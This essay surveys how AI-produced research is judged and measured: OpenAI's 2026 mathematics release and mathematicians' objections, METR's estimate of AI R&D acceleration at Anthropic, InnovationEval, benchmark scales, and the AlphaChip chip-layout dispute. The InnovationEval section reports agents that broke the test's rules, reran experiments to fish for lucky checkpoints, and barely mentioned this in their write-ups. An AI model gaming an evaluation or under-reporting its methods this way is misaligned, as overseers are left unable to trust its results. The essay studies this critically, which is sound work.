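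A model that forecasts citations from the abstract alone would give the same forecast to a sound paper and to one with the same abstract but invented results. Because it is trained on past papers, it will tend to favour topics that were already popular and may miss a paper that starts a new one. A funder could reasonably use its forecasts to decide which of a thousand papers to read first. Rewarding an AI agent for a high forecast would be a mistake, because the easiest way to raise the forecast is to write about whatever attracts citations.

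The remaining way to judge a result is to wait and see what other people build on it. This evidence is the most convincing and the slowest to arrive. The assessor should record whether later authors use only the statement of the result or also its method. A theorem can be very useful in proving other results even if nobody reads its proof, but new methods are what let mathematicians solve other kinds of problems.

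### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test these methods because machine-checked proof can settle whether a result is true, leaving only its value in dispute. It also has plenty of results to judge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the total, and how large the achievement seems depends on which figure from that breakdown one quotes.

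| What one counts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Given to the model | 4,000 |
| Included in the release | 372 |
| Solved in full | about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 |
| With a complete proof in Lean | about 156 |
| On ProofAtlas's list of 500 | 90 |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on each. That rate is remarkably high for problems of this kind. OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate, but the lower figure is a better guide to how the model would do on the next problem. By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

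The most striking paper concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, at horizontal positions between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis places them all on the centre line at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

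Leech and colleagues rate each result separately for significance, originality, follow-ups and practical use, which is sensible here because the ratings for this result differ widely. They call its significance unprecedented, because many other theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. They are much less sure about its originality, since the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. It has no practical use. They found one new paper that builds on it and four others in the same release that cite it, but those four are weaker evidence because they come from the same project.

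A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared six weeks later, and it implies everything the October paper had proved about the zeros of the zeta function. The October paper also covers a wider family of functions, and its new technique may still be useful. But a panel that ranked the paper's importance in October could reasonably have ranked it differently in December.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave of results. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved within six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The analysis also tests the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can refute a conjecture without explaining much. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth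 of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%.

Counting mentions avoids having to ask anyone for an opinion. But a mention is evidence of fame, and a problem can be famous because it is easy to state or because its field publishes a lot. A problem also attracts extra mentions when somebody solves it, so the ranking should count only papers published before the solution. A problem solved in 1995 had fewer years to collect mentions while it was open, which could make the past look less productive than it was. And AI companies go after famous problems, so the rate among the top 100 may not apply to mathematics in general.

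These weaknesses don't come close to explaining the increase. Thirty-two problems in six months is about 70 times the average pace of the previous 34 years. If half of them did not deserve to count, the pace would still be about 35 times that average. The weaknesses matter more for what people infer from the count, because it doesn't measure how much anyone learned from the solutions.

### Is solving problems the point?

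Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already objected to this kind of measurement in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems but say that AI companies harm the subject by using problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had called for action on the challenges AI poses to mathematics.

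The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, partly because other mathematicians then studied the proof, simplified it and eventually turned it into something a student could learn from a textbook. They say AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing the work behind them. If results arrive faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in understanding. The medallists also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems.

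Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees with part of this in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him understand later lessons. He objects, however, that mathematicians have always varied in what motivates them. Some want understanding and solve problems to get it. Gowers says he belongs to a second group, who want to solve problems and seek understanding as a means, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.

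Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. In his view, a formally verified AI proof adds to the theorems they can use. He also considers it a discovery if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines.

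Nguyen is right that mathematicians rely on proofs they haven't read, but they usually know that somebody else has read them and could explain them. The medallists fear a literature in which nobody can explain the proofs. Nguyen's examples show that mathematics can tolerate partial understanding, but not that it could do without understanding altogether.

The other response, by the researcher M. Levent Doğan, is harder for the medallists to answer. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists. He argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and then improve no further. If AI can eventually explain its proofs well, the gap between solving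 and understanding may be temporary.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results in the October release, but that people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics progresses. He has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them, some of them practical. The value of the results therefore depends largely on whether anyone does the work of understanding them. Aaronson welcomes the release, but he and the medallists disagree less than their tone suggests. He also allows that the understanding could be left to AI models.

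### What each side would accept

The declaration is fairly clear that its signatories would count an AI-written proof as a success once mathematicians had isolated its new idea, credited the work it drew on, explained it to others and used it elsewhere. Nguyen would settle for a verified theorem that other people find useful, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Gowers thinks mathematics benefits from having people of both kinds, which suggests reporting both forms of success.

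Part of the dispute is a prediction that mathematicians could test. They could draw a random sample of problems that AI solved in 2026 and match each with one of similar rank that people solved ten or fifteen years earlier. After three years, specialists would check what share of the AI proofs had supplied a method to an independent paper on a different problem, and compare it with the share for the human proofs at the same age. If the shares were similar, the medallists would have good reason to worry less about the broken link. If other authors cited the AI papers only for their theorems, Nguyen could still call those theorems useful, but it would be hard to argue that they had advanced understanding as much as human solutions used to.

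Before they started, the two sides would have to agree on whether use in AI-written papers shows that a method is valuable. AI systems will write many of the papers published in those three years, and these may use methods from the 2026 proofs that no person has ever studied. Nguyen would probably count such papers as evidence of value. The medallists would not find them enough, because they care about ideas passing from one mathematician to another.

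## Measuring whether AI speeds up research

Even if everyone agreed on which results were valuable, they could still disagree about how many of them AI had brought forward, because people might have found some of them anyway. Acceleration is how much faster research advances with AI than it would have without it:

acceleration = progress with AI / progress without AI

Acceleration is the research output with AI divided by what the output would have been over the same period without it. Suppose a laboratory made 12 findings last year and 18 this year, after it started using an AI research agent. Its output grew by half. But if it also hired more people this year, and would have made 15 findings without the agent, the acceleration is only 18 / 15 = 1.2. Nobody can observe how many findings it would have made without the agent, so every way of measuring acceleration has to estimate that number.

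| Instrument | Stand-in for research without AI | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Similar tasks that people do without AI | Those who gain most from AI may refuse to take part |
| Staff survey | Employees' guesses | People misjudge their own speed |
| Output count | Output before AI | Each item may be worth less than before |
| Benchmark trend | The earlier trend, extended | Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score |
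| Share of work done by AI | None | AI can do most of a task while saving little time |

### Trials and surveys

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran the best-known trials, on experienced open-source programmers. In the first, in early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether a programmer could use AI on each task. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to figures that METR (2026) published with a later study. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they believed that it had. In the later study, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

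METR thinks AI probably did speed these programmers up by late 2025, but that selection hides the size of the speedup. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, to avoid doing them without AI, the trial will find no saving. This problem gets worse as AI gets better, because more people will refuse to work without it.

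Surveys can include the people who refuse, but they depend on guesses like those the programmers got wrong. Their wording is also often ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading, in which the company would be equally happy to have no AI if its technical employees each did four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Its author considered a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee might instead have meant producing four times as much of whatever AI helps with, including things nobody would have bothered to make without it. When Anthropic cited an earlier staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) gave the survey little weight because of its small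 sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

### Code counts

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI than most companies. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

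The 80% share is the least informative of them. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have long written practically all machine code, but we can't work out from that share how much time they save. The 52-fold gain is impressive, but it applies to one kind of optimisation with a clear target.

The eightfold increase in code is more useful, although Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, calls it almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) tried to convert it into a gain for the whole researcher. One of the models in the note treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, in which neither can fully replace the other. If coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output has grown by a factor M, total output grows by

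M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the result is 2.83. The note concludes that the gain is above 2 in every model it considers, but this depends on its assumptions. In the model above, the gain for a researcher who had spent only a third of the time coding would be exactly 8^(1/3) = 2. The calculation also treats a line of AI code as equal to a line of the old kind. If half of the new code were padding, M would be 4, and the same researcher's gain would be about 1.6.

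There is some reason to worry about the quality of AI-written code. METR's *Notes* summarise a test from March 2026 in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic checks.

### Science at large

Output counts are even harder to interpret for science as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of published papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed flat or slowed. They conclude that a shortage of papers was not holding science back, so a technology that produces more of them may not help. They compare producing more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth. If the limit is how fast researchers can absorb and check new work, AI could even slow progress by giving them more to get through.

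Their evidence that papers have multiplied is much stronger than their evidence that progress has not, which rests partly on contested measures such as the disruption index. The same facts could also mean that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In that case, science needed most of the extra papers just to maintain its pace, and cheap AI labour would supply what it lacks. A field whose output suddenly doubles would help distinguish the two explanations. The number of results that other people build on should change little if the limit is attention, but rise if it is difficulty.

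We can't yet tell from large studies of AI use whether it speeds up research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After authors apparently began using AI to write, their output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Complex prose had previously been a sign of a better paper, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with weaker ones.

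Neither study assigned AI to scientists at random. Ambitious scientists with large teams may adopt new tools early and would have published more anyway. Detecting AI use from text adds another bias, because scientists who post more papers in a year have more chances of being flagged as AI users. The narrowing of topics is arguably the more worrying result, because if scientists all crowd into the same areas, science as a whole could progress more slowly even as each of them publishes more.

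In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research in a paper that prominent economists had praised. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had posted the paper in November 2024. It reported that a large American company had given more than a thousand scientists an AI tool for finding materials, introducing it to them in random order, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The random order would have solved the problem of selection, but the data were confidential, so readers could not check whether they were real. A single study of this kind deserves little weight until somebody outside the project has seen the records.

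Mathematics offers better evidence because mathematicians keep lists of open problems. The jump in solved problems in 2026 is so large that the choice of proxy measure hardly matters. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a similar jump in public records of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms. Most sciences have no such lists, and a jump in solved mathematics problems is weak evidence of faster progress in chemistry, where somebody still has to run the experiments.

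### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Acceleration would matter most in AI research, because better AI could then produce better AI researchers. The most thorough attempt to measure it inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models free of charge for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

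METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
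| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. The choice of analysis matters about as much, and at the low end of that range there is hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

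Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Something other than AI may have caused part of the doubling in pace, so the doubling can't be treated as an acceleration in the sense defined above. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that 80% refers to the extra progress, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the acceleration due to AI would be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The true figure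 could be higher, because Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI during the earlier period.

METR's reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

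Readers are still in a much better position here than they were with the materials paper. METR saw Anthropic's records and had no financial stake in the answer, so there is little reason to doubt that the data exist. But readers can't repeat the analysis or decide for themselves what the hidden evidence implies. The finding is also about "well-specified tasks", but AP (2026) introduced it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a claim about everything the company does.

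### From doubled progress to researchers' labour

To double progress, AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Let c be the yearly contribution of computing and s the contribution of methods, so that total progress is c + s. If the total grows by a factor r while c stays the same, the contribution of methods must grow by a factor

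[r(c + s) − c] / s = r + (r − 1)c / s

For a doubling, r is 2. If computing and methods used to contribute equally, methods must now improve 3 times as fast. If methods used to contribute twice as much as computing, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that discovery must speed up by a factor of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra arrives at a speedup of perhaps 10 today. This is close to the gain of about 12 that some Anthropic staff informally report.

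The agreement provides limited reassurance, because METR's own trials show how unreliable such reports are. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure, r. Assume that computing and methods contribute equally. If r is 1.4, the estimate that includes all developers, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour has to grow by a factor of about 3.2. If r is 2, labour has to grow by a factor of 9. Cotra acknowledges that the factor could plausibly be substantially more or less than 10.

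If the calculation is roughly right, though, it has large implications. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold.

### Why InnovationEval gives a different answer

A month earlier, Epoch AI had published a result that seems to point the other way. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers the question in the title with "No". The evidence comes from InnovationEval, a test of whether an agent working alone can make an advance in machine learning comparable to one that people have already made. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, describe the procedure:

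1. The researchers chose a recent paper that the models had not seen in training. It introduced SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.
2. They asked each agent to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, without telling it about SDPO.
3. They gave each agent 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.
4. They compared the improvement with SDPO's and read the agents' records to see where the gains had come from.

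OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. The researchers reduced this to 15% after correcting for its method making training much slower and excluding gains from breaking the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods the agent already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

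The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because SDPO is a human success, and the test leaves out the human projects that used 3,000 hours of processor time and failed. A group of human researchers who had never heard of SDPO might also score far below it. Epoch AI has tested only one paper so far, though it plans to add more.

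Both findings can be true, because speeding researchers up is different from replacing them. Suppose AI takes over the tasks that used to fill nine-tenths of a researcher's week, such as writing code and running experiments, but can't choose what to try next. The researcher finishes a week's work in half a day, a tenfold speedup, but an agent given the whole project would still fail. People at Anthropic do the remaining tenth of the work, which no one did for the agents in InnovationEval.

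The two studies also measured different kinds of progress. METR's index rises with any improvement on well-specified tasks, so many small gains can add up, while InnovationEval requires a single new idea of publishable quality. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay about the shadow evaluation, argues that the benchmarks used to judge automated AI research cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI had found the same pattern in April. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, but those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models against automatic checks.

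The findings would conflict only if doubled progress required agents that could do research alone. If agents kept scoring near 15% on future versions of InnovationEval while Anthropic's pace kept rising, that would suggest people's judgement was still essential. It could also mean that the index was measuring something other than research ability.

### When the tests run out

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) update METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. They also say in the paper's full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

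The tasks are part of the reason. METR had found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as in METR's earlier trend, it would reach 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, in a year. Timing even five people on one task of that length would take about four months of expert labour, and by then testing the next model might require a longer task. For the update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating takes less work than timing people, but it brings back the guesswork that the time horizon was meant to avoid.

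The other difficulty is measuring judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to what a research director does, but grading them takes experts' time, and experts can disagree. A laboratory may therefore be able to measure AI precisely on tasks it already does well, but only very roughly on the tasks that limit the laboratory's research.

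### Fourteen metrics

Since each instrument fails in its own way, one response is to use many at once. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers. They include the following:

| What people want to know | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the work? | Evaluations on AI research tasks; randomised comparisons of people and AI |
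| How much does it do in practice? | Staff surveys; AI use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time |
| Has the organisation changed? | Number of researchers; distribution of computing power; share of spending that goes on capital; lists of what AI systems may do without asking |
| Can people still oversee it? | Reviews of errors that oversight missed; incidents in which AI subverted controls |

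The organisational metrics are useful because they don't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. If AI replaces research labour, spending should move from salaries to computing. Spending would also shift this way if the company bought more chips to train larger models, so capital's share of spending needs to be read alongside the number of researchers and what the chips are used for. If headcount falls, more computing goes to AI agents and the pace of research holds up, that is strong evidence that agents are doing the research.

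Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research, since AI might speed up one more than the other. A single figure for acceleration would hide the difference. They suggest that outsiders start by estimating headcount and computing from public sources, and that governments set up confidential reporting for figures companies won't publish. This would help regulators, but it wouldn't let independent researchers test the conclusions.

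### A scale without a fixed unit

More data will not fix a problem that affects every benchmark trend. Suppose that scores on an index have been rising by 13.6 points a year, and that a new model scores 5.8 points above the trend. Dividing one by the other gives its lead:

5.8 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5.1 months

The model seems to have arrived about five months early. Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that calculations like this rely on the unproven assumption that each point on the scale represents the same amount of capability. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on a benchmark may represent a small improvement at one end of the scale and an enormous one at the other. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

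In the example, we can keep the same models and stretch the scale so that each 13.6-point increase on the old scale doubles the score on the new one.

| | Original score | Stretched score |
|---|---|---|
| Trend two years ago | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Trend one year ago | 113.6 | 2.0 |
| Trend today | 127.2 | 4.0 |
| New model | 133.0 | 5.4 |

Both columns put the models in the same order, and no test result favours one scale over the other. The trend rose by the same amount each year on the original scale, but on the stretched scale it rose by 1 point in the first year and 2 in the second, so the yearly gain doubled. On the stretched scale, the new model is 1.4 points above a trend that gained 2 points in the past year, which makes it about eight months early instead of five. Someone who extended the doubling instead of last year's gain would get five months again, but choosing what to extend is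 the same decision as choosing the scale.

Whether AI models' research ability appears to be improving faster can depend on the metric. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. One metric was how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert. The top performer, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the expert. By this metric, progress has sped up sharply, with the frontier models' advantage doubling every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When models are judged by their final score on each problem, the pace has not changed, and performance doubles about every 14.6 months throughout.

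A likely explanation is that results improve more and more slowly as one adds computing, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a very large saving in computing. Either scale can be appropriate, depending on whether one wants to spend less on experiments or get the best possible result.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes on one scale, so Lewis's objection applies to it too. The objection is weaker if the change was sudden. Smoothly stretching a scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given moment by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A sharp bend in October 2025 would therefore appear on any smoothly related scale, while a gradual curve could disappear, as the doubling does when one converts the stretched scale back to the original. With a few dozen noisy scores, it is hard to tell a sharp bend from a gradual curve.

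Measuring acceleration in months avoids the need for a unit of capability. Before a new model arrives, forecasters could list particular results, such as matching SDPO without having seen it, and estimate when research at the old pace would produce each one. If the results came earlier than forecast, the difference in months would be an estimate of the acceleration. That estimate would still rest on guesses about a world without AI, but the forecasters would have made those guesses before anyone knew when the results would arrive.

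## Designing an evaluation that opponents can accept

Most disputes about AI-produced research begin with no forecasts on record and no agreed test. A company announces that its system beats human experts, critics test the system and find that it doesn't, and the company replies that they ran the wrong test. If nobody agreed on a test beforehand, each side can keep preferring the test it wins. If the data are private, outsiders can't run a better one. And if everyone who has run a test has a stake in the answer, readers have little to go on except who is speaking, so they may side with the more eminent researcher, with the employer that decides what its staff can publish, or with whoever shares their politics.

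### Google's chip-design paper

A computer chip contains large components called macros, such as memory arrays, among vast numbers of much smaller ones. The placement of the macros affects the length of the wires, and longer wires make a chip slower and less efficient. Engineers place macros by hand or with software. One of the oldest methods, simulated annealing, starts with any layout and makes many small changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that help and sometimes accepts one that hurts, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout.

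In June 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a chip-layout method, later named AlphaChip, in *Nature*. A neural network places the macros one at a time and learns by trial and error from a score for each finished layout. Calculating the real wiring takes too long, so the score combines quick estimates of wire length, density and congestion. The researchers trained the network on 20 sections, or blocks, of Google's AI chips and tested it on five others. They wrote that it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics" in under six hours.

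The Google engineer Satrajit Chatterjee and others disagreed, and argued in a paper that simulated annealing did better when properly set up. Google declined to publish it in early 2022 and fired Chatterjee that March. He sued, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for refusing to take part in conduct he believed was illegal. A judge let the case proceed in 2023 without deciding whether the allegations were true.

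In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean say that an independent committee at Google found that the internal paper's experiments did not support its claims. They also quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the whistleblower had suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Chatterjee's complaint alleges that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, chaired the committee. An outsider can't tell from any of this whether annealing did better. Google had decided whether to allow publication of a criticism of its own research, and the dispute had moved to a court that was considering why an employee lost his job.

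Andrew Kahng, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the Google paper for *Nature* and praised it in an accompanying commentary. He then worked with Chung-Kuan Cheng and others on the main outside test, an attempt to reproduce the paper's method. In 2023 they reported that human experts and simulated annealing beat the method in most of their tests, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. That September, *Nature* added a note that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that the journal withdrew Kahng's commentary the next day because he had changed his assessment.

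Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run their method as published. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) repeats the experiments with changes meant to answer the objections.

| Objection to the first test | Change in the second |
|---|---|
| The network had no practice on other chips (pre-training) | The team used Google's released pre-trained model and also pre-trained its own |
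| 26 processes generated practice layouts, compared with Google's 512 | 256 processes, with longer runs to compensate |
| 8 graphics processors, compared with Google's 16 | Still 8, but each learning step used as many examples as Google's |
| Training stopped too early | Twice as many rounds of training, and up to two more attempts on large designs if training failed |
| The test chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | New 7-nanometre test designs |

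They again concluded that human designers and simulated annealing did better, with much less computing. One of their measures was the length of the finished wiring. The units differ between rows, and lower is better.

| Design | AlphaChip, as run in San Diego | Annealing | Academic program (RePlAce) | Commercial program | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 465 | 398 | 513 | 405 | 468 |
| BlackParrot | 332 | 289 | 269 | 231 | 259 |
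| MemPool | 112 | 115 | 113 | 103 | 108 |

AlphaChip's wires were 9% to 44% longer than the commercial program's. AlphaChip narrowly beat the human layout on one of the three designs and lost on the other two. Its record against annealing was the same. These results make it hard to believe that the 2021 method was far ahead of everything else. They are weaker evidence about whether the method beat Google's own engineers, because the human layouts came from people at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego.

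The two sides also disagree about what counts as a fair test. Goldie and colleagues compare testing AlphaChip without pre-training to testing a Go program that has never seen a game. Cheng and colleagues answer that the main results in *Nature* don't show a benefit from pre-training. They add that, according to Google's own instructions in January 2022, training from scratch gave comparable or better results. So pre-training may be the method's main attraction but not have been needed for the *Nature* results.

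Their argument about old chips is similar. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, points out that the standard estimate of wire length for a group of connected points is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

Markov argues that if a new technology halves every distance, it also halves every layout's estimated wire length, so the layout with the shortest estimated wires stays the same. Old public designs are therefore a fair test on this measure, but the argument doesn't cover congestion, which is also part of AlphaChip's score. Goldie and colleagues reply that wiring becomes congested sooner on the newest chips, so the scoring needs different weights on old ones.

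### The evidence outsiders can't check

Google's best evidence is an internal study from May 2020. For each of 20 blocks, the responsible engineer ranked layouts without knowing whether each came from AlphaChip, human experts or one of two commercial programs. Seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with four ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would occur about 0.05% of the time.

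This design was better than the published comparison on five blocks. But Google has not released the blocks, and Goldie and colleagues say software licences prohibit public comparisons with the commercial programs. An outsider would also want to know whether these 20 blocks overlapped with the 20 used for practice.

Google also uses AlphaChip in its own products. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits it with layouts in three generations of Google's AI chips, and Goldie and colleagues put the number at 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its paper, which seems unlikely given how much money depends on those chips. But production use shows only that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for Google, not that another program with the same computing power would have done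 worse.

*Nature* finished its investigation in 2024, published an addendum and removed its warning. Goldie and colleagues quote a private message in which an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov thinks the addendum resolved none of the major concerns. Readers could have weighed these two opinions more easily if *Nature* had also published the reasons for its decision.

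The paper has not been retracted, and no independent team has published a successful replication. Cheng and colleagues write that neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025. Goldie and colleagues likewise complain that they asked for the first San Diego study's circuit files more than ten times without success. The software has also changed. Cheng and colleagues left out a newer version that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because they wanted to test the claims from 2021. Google's current tool could therefore be excellent even if those claims were wrong.

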